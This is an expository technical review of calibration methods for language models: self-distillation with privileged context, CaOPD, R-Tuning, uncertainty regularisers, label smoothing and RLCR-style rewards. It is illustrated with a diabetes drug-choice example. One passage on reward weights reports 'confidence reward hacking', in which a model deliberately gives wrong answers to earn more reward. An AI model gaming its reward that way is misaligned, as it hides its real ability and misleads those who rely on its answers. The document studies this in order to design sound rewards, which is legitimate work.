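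The teacher can be a larger model or the student itself with extra information in its prompt, usually called privileged context. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), for example, the teacher's prompt contains a problem and a reference solution, while the student's prompt contains only the problem. The teacher only assigns probabilities to the student's text. Using the student as its own teacher avoids running a larger model.

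*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study from Salesforce, used two existing methods to examine how privileged context affects confidence. SDFT puts a correct answer from the dataset into the teacher's prompt, and SDPO puts in one of the student's own correct attempts. Every answer ended with a stated confidence between 0 and 1, so the student learned to imitate the teacher's confidence along with its reasoning.

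### The information gap

Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions about this arrangement. To illustrate them, suppose that 60 per cent of the patients who fit the shortened question have healthy kidneys and should get metformin, and the other 40 per cent should get linagliptin. A student that always answers "metformin" is right 60 per cent of the time.

Let X be the question, Z the privileged context (here the kidney result), and R a variable that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The student's success rate is μ(X) = P(R = 1 | X) = 0.6. With the kidney result, the probability that "metformin" is right becomes μ_T(X, Z) = P(R = 1 | X, Z), which is 1 for a patient with healthy kidneys and 0 for one with failing kidneys. The proposition on the information gap is that no function of the question alone can reproduce μ_T if Z carries any information about R that X lacks. The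 best prediction g(X), measured by squared error, is the student's own success rate, and even that leaves an error of

min E[(μ_T(X, Z) − g(X))²] = E[Var(μ_T(X, Z) | X)] > 0.

In the example, the best prediction is 0.6 and the remaining error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. To be calibrated, a student should therefore output 0.6, whatever the teacher outputs.

Another proposition concerns entropy. If A is the answer, then

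H(A | X, Z) = H(A | X) − I(A; Z | X),

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about A. Without the kidney result, a 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.67 nats. A teacher that knows the result and answers with 0.99/0.01 has an entropy of 0.06. Zhang and colleagues call the consequence for the student entropy collapse, meaning that training forces its probabilities to become as sharp as the teacher's.

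The inequality only describes the teacher, though. How sharp the student becomes depends on the loss. SDFT and SDPO minimise the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ q_c ln(q_c / p_c),

where q_c is the student's probability for option c and p_c the teacher's. This loss is large when the student gives some probability to an option that the teacher considers almost impossible. Averaged over both kinds of patient, it is lowest when the student gives metformin 0.71, which is more than the true 0.60. If the teacher's certainty rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the student's best value rises to 0.80. Cross-entropy, the loss used in ordinary distillation, would lead to 0.60 in both cases, because its optimum is the average of the teacher's predictions. For a one-word answer, then, the overconfidence comes from the information gap and the reverse KL together.

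Research on mathematics problems supports this qualification. *E$^2$-OPSD* (2026) describes the opposite failure under forward KL, which has the same optimum as cross-entropy. Training with a teacher that had been given the answer kept spreading the student's probability more widely, until its entropy was too high. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) changed how the loss treats tokens the student is already confident about, which gave higher accuracy and a lower ECE on MATH500 than the standard loss.

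The remaining proposition concerns how privileged contexts are selected. Developers choose contexts that help, such as correct solutions, so the teacher succeeds more often than the student would alone. In the example, a teacher that knows the kidney result picks the right drug every time, and its success rate is 40 percentage points higher than the student's. In symbols, E[μ_T(X, Z) − μ(X)] > 0 when Z comes from a selection of helpful contexts. The proof rests on the assumption that the teacher does at least as well as the student on every question and better on some. This assumption is realistic, but the proof adds little to it, because a higher average follows directly.

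None of the propositions shows what confidence a teacher will assign to a student's wrong answer. A teacher given linagliptin as the correct answer could assign "metformin" a confidence near 0, which would be a very useful correction. Whether it does so depends on the prompt. In the example SDFT prompt that Zhang and colleagues print, the model answer ends with "Confidence: 1.0", and some of the inflated confidence may simply be copied from that line.

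*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) independently found that, in mathematics, a model writes with less doubt when it has seen the solution. It then prompted the teacher to include as much uncertainty as it could. The responses became 65 per cent longer, but the prompt only partly restored the missing reasoning behaviour.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, borrows a rule from robotics: privileged context is safe if the student can work it out from the information it will have in use, and harmful if the student would have to presuppose or memorise it. The kidney result could be safe or harmful, depending on the question. Laboratories estimate the filtration rate from blood creatinine, age and sex. If the question gives those, a teacher that sees the estimate is showing the student the result of a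 calculation it could learn to do. If the question leaves out creatinine, the student can only memorise the estimate.

### How CaOPD replaces the confidence target

The remedy proposed by Zhang and colleagues is calibration-aware on-policy distillation, or CaOPD. The student still learns its reasoning from the better-informed teacher, but learns its confidence from its own record of right and wrong answers. Take the full diabetes question, for which linagliptin is correct, and K = 8 samples:

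1. Sample eight answers from the student, which sees only the question, and mark them against the answer key. If five say linagliptin and three say metformin, the share correct is 5/8 = 0.625.
2. Sample one more answer from the student. If it ends with "Confidence: 0.95", write 0.625 over the 0.95.
3. Put a correct answer into the teacher's prompt, and write 0.625 over the confidence stated there too.
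4. Compute the student's and the teacher's token probabilities along the edited answer, and update the student to reduce the reverse KL.

Before the confidence line, the teacher influences the student in almost the same way as in standard distillation. At that line, the teacher's probabilities favour "0.625" because its own prompt contains that number, so the student learns to write it.

The training program draws new samples as the student improves. If the student later gets seven of eight right, the target becomes 0.875. SDPO already samples several answers per question to find a successful one, so CaOPD can reuse them with almost no extra computation. With SDFT, CaOPD has to sample K extra answers per training question. After training, either student gives its answer and confidence in one pass.

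Eight samples give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 0.625, the standard error is 0.17. *REIN* (2026) calculates that if a model gets all eight samples wrong, its true success rate could still be as high as 31 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). If it gets all 64 of 64 samples wrong, that limit falls below 5 per cent. Some of this noise should average out over many similar training questions.

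Zhang and colleagues tried values of K from 1 to 32. Accuracy hardly changed, while calibration improved up to K = 8 but little beyond it. They attribute the poor calibration at small K to coarse targets, since one sample can only give 0 or 1. But these targets are still correct on average, so a student trained with cross-entropy could learn an intermediate value such as 0.625 from them. Their student may have failed to do so partly because of the reverse KL, which favours the more common of two conflicting targets.

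### Results on chemistry questions and tool use

Zhang and colleagues tested CaOPD on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, two open models with 8 and 7 billion parameters. The science task used four-option chemistry questions. In the tool-use task, ToolAlpaca, the model reads a software tool's documentation and must choose the right function and inputs for a user's request. Neither task is medical. The table gives the mean stated confidence, with the overconfidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points) in brackets.

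| Model and task | Original model | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD | SDPO | SDPO with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 0.897 (+58.7) | 0.972 (+48.1) | 0.382 (−11.8) | 0.935 (+12.9) | 0.770 (−3.3) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.971 (+32.4) | 0.996 (+32.0) | 0.699 (−0.7) | 0.973 (+31.1) | 0.652 (−5.7) |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 0.831 (+49.3) | 0.882 (+43.0) | 0.529 (+8.1) | 0.949 (+31.9) | 0.867 (+22.7) |
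| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 0.911 (+36.7) | 0.981 (+30.5) | 0.891 (+17.0) | 0.985 (+30.5) | 0.786 (+11.0) |

In all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, standard distillation raised the model's mean confidence, but accuracy rose by more, so the gap between the two shrank every time. On the chemistry questions, for example, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31.0 to 80.6 per cent and its mean confidence only from 0.897 to 0.935. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that standard distillation makes overconfidence worse and widens the gap. The models were severely overconfident before distillation, and much of that overconfidence remained afterwards.

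A better argument against standard distillation, at least in one case, is that it can make confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measure ranking by the chance that a right answer has a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. This is AUROC without the half credit for ties, so a model that always gives a confidence of 1.0 scores 0 instead of 0.5. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, the score fell from 0.396 to 0.085 with SDFT because nearly every answer had the same confidence, so no threshold could have separated many of the errors from the right answers. With CaOPD the score was 0.555, which corresponds to an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.78, depending on the number of ties. SDFT does not always make ranking worse, since it raised the same model's score on the chemistry questions from 0.307 to 0.387.

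CaOPD reduced the absolute gap in all eight comparisons with standard distillation. The most striking change was in the Qwen3-8B tool-use run, where the gap went from +32.0 points to −0.7. The model was still not well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.228. Its average gap was small because overconfidence on some requests cancelled out underconfidence on others.

Small test sets make these results less certain. The published accuracies for the SDFT runs are all multiples of 1/210 for chemistry and 1/68 for tool use, which suggests that the tests had 210 and 68 questions. If so, Qwen3-8B handled only two more tool-use requests correctly when its accuracy rose from 67.6 to 70.6 per cent. With 68 answers spread evenly over nine confidence levels from 0 to 1, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.1. The small sample could therefore explain part of the ECE of 0.228,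 but probably not all of it.

In one published example of the intended effect, a user asked for the text of Proverbs 18:24 from a Bible database. Both the SDFT and the CaOPD model chose the right function but filled in optional settings that the user had not asked for, which counted as a mistake. The SDFT model stated a confidence of 1.00 and the CaOPD model 0.10. At almost any confidence threshold, the system would have passed only the CaOPD model's answer to a person.

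### The comparison with reinforcement learning

GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, rewards a model for correct answers, and RLCR also penalises stated confidence that doesn't match the outcome. Zhang and colleagues argue that CaOPD avoids the loss of accuracy that such penalties cause. Here, CaOPD is added to SDPO and RLCR is added to ordinary reinforcement learning, so a fair test compares each with the method it was added to.

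| Model and task | Accuracy, GRPO to RLCR | ECE, GRPO to RLCR | Accuracy, SDPO to CaOPD | ECE, SDPO to CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 74.5% to 65.8% | 0.169 to 0.143 | 80.6% to 80.3% | 0.157 to 0.141 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 65.7% to 61.9% | 0.304 to 0.175 | 66.2% to 70.9% | 0.298 to 0.133 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 59.7% to 53.4% | 0.353 to 0.229 | 63.0% to 64.0% | 0.286 to 0.241 |
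| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 68.4% to 60.6% | 0.286 to 0.214 | 68.0% to 67.6% | 0.314 to 0.180 |

CaOPD's main advantage over RLCR in this study is that it preserved accuracy. It lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while RLCR lowered it by 3.8 to 8.7. The two methods were closer on calibration. RLCR reduced ECE more than CaOPD did on both science rows, and with Olmo-3-7B it ended with the lower ECE (0.229 against 0.241).

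Reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings, and a team that runs it as a baseline for its own method may not find the best ones. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-14B still stated an average confidence of 0.91 to 0.93 after 437 steps of RLCR-style training on trivia questions, while its accuracy moved between 0.69 and 0.81. Supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point reached an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.031. The researchers say they only lightly tuned the reinforcement-learning runs.

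Zhang and colleagues also tested twelve leading models on the chemistry questions and describe the overconfidence they found as a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration". Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, with 71.9 per cent accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.997. But Claude Opus 4.6 was well calibrated, with 83.8 per cent accuracy, a mean confidence of 0.838 and an ECE of 0.027, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. The vendors don't disclose enough about their training to show whether on-policy distillation caused any of these differences.

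### Where CaOPD would fall short in medicine

CaOPD needs the student's answers marked right or wrong. Exam questions come with an answer key, but for an open question about a patient, a physician may have to judge eight answers every time the program refreshes the target. Zhang and colleagues tried replacing the marks with agreement between the student's answers and one answer from the better-informed teacher. This raised the ECE only slightly, from 0.266 to 0.271 in chemistry and from 0.228 to 0.240 in tool use. But that teacher had a correct demonstration in its prompt, so someone still had to supply correct answers.

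The key can also mislead when the question lacks a detail. If developers delete the kidney result but keep the original key, "linagliptin" will still count as right and "metformin" as wrong. A student that memorises the key will score eight out of eight, so its target will be 1.0 for a question that nobody can answer as worded.

A more basic limit is that every answer to the same question gets the same target. In the example with the full diabetes question, the five correct answers and the three wrong ones would all carry a confidence of 0.625. This is calibrated, but no confidence threshold could separate the correct answers from the wrong ones. The student learns which questions are hard for it, but not which of its answers to them are wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) separates the two by having the model estimate its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how likely it is to solve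 the question, and the share of correct samples is a natural target for this estimate. After answering, it estimates how likely that particular answer is to be right. A student that had just recommended metformin for a woman with a filtration rate of 22 could then give that answer a lower confidence than it would give linagliptin.

The share of correct answers also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. In the published settings, CaOPD draws its training samples at a temperature of 1.0, but the evaluation used 0.6. If a model chooses between two single-token answers and gives the correct one a probability of 0.625 at a temperature of 1.0, that probability rises to 0.70 at 0.6. A student trained on the 0.625 figure would therefore be underconfident when run at a temperature of 0.6.

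Zhang and colleagues describe calibrated confidence as a skill that carries over to new tasks, but their results are mixed. When they trained Qwen3-8B on tool use and tested it on chemistry, CaOPD had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.358, compared with 0.599 for SDFT, but it was no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (0.348 against 0.353). When they trained on chemistry and tested on tool use, the CaOPD model got 64.7 per cent right with a mean stated confidence of 0.954, compared with 0.971 for the original model, which had the same accuracy. A hospital that trained its student model on exam questions could not assume that the model's confidence would stay calibrated on questions from the ward.

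Further training on the new task improved calibration. After training on tool use and then on chemistry, the CaOPD model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.126 on the chemistry questions, compared with 0.513 for the SDFT model.

### Teaching a model to say that it is unsure

The principle that a model's confidence should reflect its own errors is older than CaOPD. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) applied it to fine-tuning in *R-Tuning*, arguing that training a model on correct answers it doesn't know teaches it to guess. The model first answers every training question once. The program then writes the correct answer after each question, followed by "I am sure" if the model got it right and "I am unsure" if it did not. If the model had answered "metformin" to the full diabetes question, the training text would be "linagliptin" followed by "I am unsure".

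If a stronger teacher supplied the labels instead, the student would learn to write "I am sure" about something it had just got wrong. One answer per question is still a crude test, because a question that the model gets right five times in eight could end up with either label.

The R-Tuning model gives an answer and then completes the phrase "I am" with its level of certainty. The evaluation combined the probability of the answer with that of the phrase, and used average precision, which is the accuracy above each threshold, averaged over all thresholds. It covered models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on two tests, ParaRel (factual questions) and MMLU (exam questions). R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. On subjects seen in training, the improvement was usually under one point, but it was 17 points for the largest model on MMLU (68.9 against 51.9). Results varied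 more on subjects held out of training. On the held-out ParaRel subjects, R-Tuning scored 13 points higher with the largest model and 3.5 points lower with the 7-billion-parameter model. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't isolate the quality of the refusals.

A variant of R-Tuning labels questions without using the answer key. It samples ten answers to each question, computes their entropy and labels the most uncertain half of the questions "unsure". This generally scored higher than the original. But the 50 per cent cutoff is arbitrary, so a model that answers 90 per cent of the questions correctly would still learn to label half of them "unsure". A hospital would therefore have to recalibrate the model before setting a threshold.

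Hou and colleagues used on-policy distillation to train a student model to abstain on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about short passages, including some that the passages don't answer. Their method, contrastive on-policy distillation, compares the student with a stronger teacher and a weaker model. The loss applies only to tokens for which the student's probability lies between the other two, by a margin of at least 0.05. For example, if the first token of "unanswerable" has a probability of 0.8 in the teacher, 0.5 in the student and 0.2 in the weaker model, the loss raises the student's probability, with a weight of tanh(ln(0.8/0.2)) = 0.88. If the order is reversed, the loss lowers the student's probability.

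With Qwen3-1.7B as the student, Qwen3-4B as the strong teacher and Qwen3-0.6B as the weak one, the rates of correct abstention were as follows:

| Model or method | Correct abstention |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 55.68% |
| Strong teacher | 62.32% |
| Distillation with reverse KL | 63.13% |
| Distillation with forward KL | 69.86% |
| Contrastive on-policy distillation | 71.59% |

The share of all questions on which the student's response exactly matched the reference also rose, from 60.14 to 72.09 per cent, so the student did not improve its abstention by declining everything. Most of the improvement in abstention came from ordinary on-policy distillation with forward KL, which added 14 points. The contrast with the weak model added less than 2 more. With Llama models, forward and reverse KL were about equally good, and the contrastive method reached 73.04 per cent.

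These results fit the information-gap explanation. The teacher and the student read the same passage, so when the teacher finds no answer in it, the student has the same reason to abstain. A diabetes question that omits the kidney result is similar, provided that the teacher doesn't see the result either. But the SQuAD task only tests whether a model can tell if a given text contains an answer. A medical system also has to notice when it doesn't know enough to answer a complete question.

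### Smaller students and longer tasks

In the CaOPD experiments, the student was as large as its teacher. A hospital that wants a student that is cheap to run would use a larger teacher, which would have medical knowledge the student lacks, even when both are given the same question. According to *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), matching a larger model's predictions transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration. A larger teacher can still help if it evaluates what the student has written instead of passing on its own certainty. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) does this with on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer with an estimate of its reliability, and a stronger model corrects both, token by token.

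Zhang and colleagues applied CaOPD to Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model's mean confidence fell to about 0.3, compared with 1.0 for the SDFT version. They present this as a success, but the CaOPD version's accuracy was about 58 per cent, so it had become underconfident by almost 30 points.

Small errors in confidence matter more when a model works as an agent on a task with several steps. A medical agent might look up the patient's record, find the latest kidney result, check a guideline and then recommend a drug. Suppose a student completes each of ten steps correctly 95 per cent of the time but gives its confidence as 97 per cent. If the steps are independent, the stated confidence implies a 74 per cent chance that the whole task succeeds, but the true chance is 60 per cent. An early mistake often affects later steps, so the true figure could be higher or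 lower. In the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) use a counterexample to show that confidence can be calibrated at every step and still be wrong for the whole task. In their tests on short chains of questions, multiplying the confidences of the steps overestimated the chance of success, mainly because the models were overconfident at each step. On longer tasks, the dependence between steps also had a substantial effect.

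## What uncertainty regularisation does to confidence

To restrain a student's confidence, engineers add a penalty to the distillation loss:

L = L_distil + λR.

L_distil measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The regulariser R, which is weighted by λ, is usually larger when the student's probabilities are sharper. With λ = 0, the student learns only to copy the teacher.

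A simple choice for R is −(1/K) Σ ln q_c, the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the K options and the student's probabilities q_c. If L_distil is the ordinary cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities p_c, the total loss is lowest at

q_c = (p_c + λ/K) / (1 + λ).

A larger λ therefore moves every probability closer to 1/K. Suppose a teacher is 95 per cent confident in every answer but right only 80 per cent of the time, and each question has four options. A student that reaches the lowest loss then behaves as follows:

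| λ | Student's confidence | ECE | Coverage at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 100% |
| 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0% |
| 0.27 | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0% |

As λ grows, the student's entropy rises and its coverage at a fixed threshold falls. Calibration error falls until the overconfidence is gone, then rises again as the student becomes underconfident. The best λ depends on how overconfident the teacher was. If the teacher was already well calibrated, any λ above 0 makes the student's calibration worse.

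### Label smoothing and entropy rewards

Label smoothing applies the same idea to the training targets. With K options and a smoothing level of ε, the target for the correct option is 1 − ε + ε/K and the target for each wrong option is ε/K. This is equivalent to setting λ = ε/(1 − ε) in the formula above, so ε = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 0.11. Unlike a teacher's soft target, a smoothed label gives every wrong option the same probability, so the student can't learn from it that linagliptin is the most plausible alternative to metformin.

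With ε = 0.1 and four options, the target for the correct answer is 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925. A student that meets its targets is never more confident than that. If a hospital keeps an old abstention threshold of 0.95, the system abstains on every question, even if the student's answers are as accurate as before.

Suppose smoothing turns each probability p into 0.9p + 0.025. The old threshold of 0.95 then corresponds to 0.88, and a system that uses 0.88 answers the same questions as before. Real student models don't follow this formula exactly, so engineers have to set the threshold again on labelled questions after training.

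Another common regulariser is the negative entropy of the student's output, R = Σ q_c ln q_c, which is also lowest when all the options are equally probable. This penalty increases much less than the label-smoothing penalty when the student becomes extremely confident. If the student lowers the probability of each of three wrong options from 0.01 to 0.0001, the label-smoothing penalty rises from 3.46 to 6.91. The entropy penalty rises only from −0.17 to −0.003, and it can never exceed 0.

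A weight that suits one regulariser therefore doesn't indicate what weight suits the other. With the answer key as the target and four options, an entropy weight of 0.1 gives a best-fitting confidence of 0.9999. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers it to 0.925, and matching that takes an entropy weight of about 0.3.

### Restraining a Dirichlet student

A Dirichlet student outputs a distribution over probability vectors, so training can regularise its mean probabilities α_c/α0, its concentration α0, or both. Nemani and colleagues compared three ways of doing this.

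A common regulariser pulls the student towards the uniform Dirichlet distribution, in which every α_c is 1 and all probability vectors are equally likely. The penalty is the KL divergence from the student's distribution to the uniform one:

R = ln Γ(α0) − Σ ln Γ(α_c) − ln Γ(K) + Σ (α_c − 1) [ψ(α_c) − ψ(α0)].

This lowers α0 and moves the mean probabilities towards 1/K. Nemani and colleagues object that it treats having little evidence as having no preference between the options. A student might have seen few similar patients and still have some reason to favour metformin.

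Their alternative fixes α0 at a constant C by rescaling the α_c values after each training step. The mean probabilities can still favour one option, but α0 can no longer indicate that one question is less familiar to the student than another. That signal was the main reason for choosing a Dirichlet student.

A low fixed α0 can also reduce the mean probabilities indirectly. Suppose every teacher prediction on a two-option question is 0.95. With α0 fixed, the Dirichlet loss is lowest where

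ψ(α_1) − ψ(α_2) = ln(0.95/0.05).

The solution gives a mean probability of only 0.81 for α0 = 2 and 0.91 for α0 = 10. If α0 can grow freely, the mean approaches 0.95.

The third regulariser pulls each question's α0 towards a learned average for the dataset, ᾱ0:

R = (α0 − ᾱ0)².

The penalty lets α0 vary between questions but discourages outliers in both directions, so it also raises α0 for unfamiliar questions. It doesn't limit the average, because if α0 rises by the same amount for every question, ᾱ0 can rise with it and the penalty stays the same.

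Nemani and colleagues tested these regularisers on students of the Laplace teacher, using the same review, comment and topic classification tasks as before. These are the expected calibration errors:

| Regulariser | Amazon | SST2 | Yahoo | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| Pull to uniform Dirichlet | 0.053 | 0.067 | 0.157 | 0.111 |
| α0 fixed at K | 0.077 | 0.071 | 0.148 | 0.077 |
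| α0 fixed at 5K | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| Pull to average α0 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.065 |

Students trained without regularisation were the best calibrated on Amazon and Yahoo, and those trained with α0 fixed at five times the number of classes were best on SST2 and YouTube. Regularising towards the uniform Dirichlet raised the expected calibration error on Yahoo from 0.012 to 0.157, while accuracy stayed at 73.2 per cent. If all of the calibration error was underconfidence, the student's average confidence was about 57.5 per cent.

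The Laplace teacher was already well calibrated, so its students had inherited little overconfidence for a regulariser to remove. The same penalties might work better with an overconfident teacher. Nemani and colleagues also don't report the weight λ for the two penalties, and a smaller weight might have done less damage.

The two improvements with α0 = 5K are uncertain because each regularised result comes from a single run. On YouTube, the improvement from 0.021 to 0.018 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.005 between unregularised runs. On SST2, the improvement is larger, but the test set has only 872 sentences. Even a perfectly calibrated student with the same accuracy would have an expected ECE of about 0.005 there, so the result of 0.003 is partly due to luck.

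Another experiment used the prompt-ensemble teacher on YouTube, where the Dirichlet student had been badly calibrated. The best fixed α0 was about 10 for accuracy, NLL and Brier score but about 100 for ECE. Nemani and colleagues found these values on the test set and say it is an open question how to choose α0 in advance.

### How lower confidence can spoil the ranking

If a student matched its smoothed targets exactly, smoothing wouldn't change the ranking of its answers, because 0.9p + 0.025 rises with p. But Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that smoothing consistently made abstention less effective in image models.

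They trained models from scratch to classify ImageNet photographs and to label every pixel in street scenes, changing only the level of smoothing. Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when the models answered everything, but as coverage fell, the smoothed models soon did worse than the ordinary ones. At a maximum error rate of 1 per cent on ImageNet, the smoothed models could classify almost no images.

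The damage was greater when the images were unfamiliar. Xia and colleagues added sketches of the same objects to the test photographs and had a model answer only for the 10 per cent of images it was most confident about.

| Smoothing level | Error rate, photographs | Error rate, sketches | Error rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
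| 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 10.0% |

Smoothing therefore left the model relatively overconfident on the images it classified least reliably. A similar effect in medicine would be dangerous, because a system should be most cautious about unusual patients.

The explanation that Xia and colleagues propose comes from the training gradients. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, smoothing adds a downward push on the score of the model's top option (its score before the softmax) proportional to

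ε (1 − P_error − 1/K),

where P_error is the true probability that this option is wrong. The push is weaker when an error is more likely. Suppose a model gives metformin 0.95 on two four-option questions. On one, metformin has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and on the other only 40 per cent. With ε = 0.1, the extra push is 0.07 for the first question and 0.015 for the second, so smoothing lowers the deserved confidence almost five times as strongly.

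In this example, ordinary cross-entropy still corrects the undeserved confidence, with a downward push of 0.55 on the second question and none on the first. Smoothing narrows the difference between the two pushes from 0.55 to 0.495 but does not reverse it. The argument therefore explains why the ranking is worse with smoothing than without it, but not how much worse. As further evidence, Xia and colleagues show that on test images, a smoothed model's wrong answers tend to have higher top scores than its right answers with the same softmax probability. In the ordinary model, the top scores of these right and wrong answers are about the same.

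Their repair, logit normalisation, uses this difference. It replaces the softmax probability with the top option's normalised score,

(v_max + s) / (Σ |v_k + s|^p)^(1/p),

where the v_k are the scores before the softmax, s subtracts their mean, and engineers choose the power p on a validation set. Ignoring s, take two questions with scores of (4, 1) and (6, 3). The softmax gives the top option 0.95 in both cases because the scores differ by 3. With p = 2, the normalised scores are 0.97 and 0.89, so the question with the higher top score now ranks as less certain.

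Logit normalisation recovered most of the lost performance in the smoothed models and made little difference to the others. It requires access to the model's scores but no retraining. It might also work less well for short lists of drugs. Subtracting the mean score hardly mattered in the image tasks because the mean was already close to 0, but in the two-option example it would turn both pairs of scores into (1.5, −1.5) and remove the difference between the pairs.

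### Penalties that depend on whether the answer was right

None of the regularisers so far takes into account whether the student's answer was right. A Brier penalty does. If a model states confidence c and its answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest at c = p. This penalty lowers confidence when the model is overconfident and raises it when the model is underconfident.

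On its own, though, this penalty can favour bad answers. At c = p, the remaining penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right, but a model that names a drug that is certain to be wrong and states a confidence of 0 has no penalty.

RLCR, the reinforcement learning method that served as a comparison for CaOPD, avoids this by also rewarding correctness. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, define its reward as

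y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With calibrated confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The formula resembles the combined training objective, with correctness in place of the match with a teacher and λ equal to 1.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined other weights on the Brier penalty in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. With weight k, the expected reward is p − kp(1 − p), which rises with p over the whole range only if k is at most 1.

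| Chance that the answer is right | Brier penalty alone | RLCR, k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the weight k is 2, a model whose best answer has a 40 per cent chance of being right earns more reward by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and observed it in training on practical datasets. Engineers therefore can't keep raising the weight to improve calibration. A logarithmic penalty has the same flaw at any weight because it has no upper limit.

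Some safe rewards penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. One gives c, the stated confidence, for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Its expected value is still highest when c equals p, the probability of being right, but a wrong answer at a confidence of 0.99 scores −3.62, compared with −0.98 under RLCR. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, models trained with such rewards tended to be underconfident.

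### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so those questions lacked necessary information, like the medical question with the missing kidney result.

| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
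|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, a smaller drop than the 3.8 to 8.7 points that Zhang and colleagues measured on chemistry and tool use. The ordinary model's token probabilities (second row) were badly calibrated but ranked the answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. For abstention on this dataset, an order-preserving correction fitted on a calibration set might therefore have worked as well, without changing the training.

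RLCR had a clearer advantage on six other datasets of general knowledge, science and mathematics questions. Its AUROC averaged 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary model's token probabilities, and its ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.42. An ECE of 0.21 is still far too high for an abstention threshold derived from the harms of errors and abstentions to be reliable.

Part of the improvement came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but its average response fell from 249 tokens to 113. The shorter responses may be worth the loss in calibration for a hospital that wants a student model that is cheap to run.

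A well-calibrated model can still answer very few questions at a low error rate. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) measured how many mathematics questions a model could answer with at most 5 per cent of the answers wrong. An RLCR model could answer only 0.8 per cent of them, although its overall accuracy was 73.1 per cent. One reason is that models tend to state their confidence using a few round numbers, so many questions share the same score. If a model states its highest confidence on 60 questions and gets five of them wrong, the error rate in that group is 8 per cent. A confidence threshold can then meet the 5 per cent limit only by withholding every answer.

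Their alternative compares each answer with others from the same stage of training. The program pools the answers, finds the threshold τ that gives the highest coverage within a chosen error limit, and rewards each answer with

(2y − 1) × sign(c − τ) × |c − τ|^p.

Here the researchers choose the power p. With τ = 0.5 and p = 2, a right answer has a reward of 0.04 at a confidence of 0.7 and −0.04 at 0.3, and a wrong answer has the opposite rewards. Further rewards encourage the model to spread its confidence over the range from 0 to 1. Rodriguez and Rohrbach call one of these an entropy reward, but it concerns how confidence varies between answers, not the probabilities of the options within a question.

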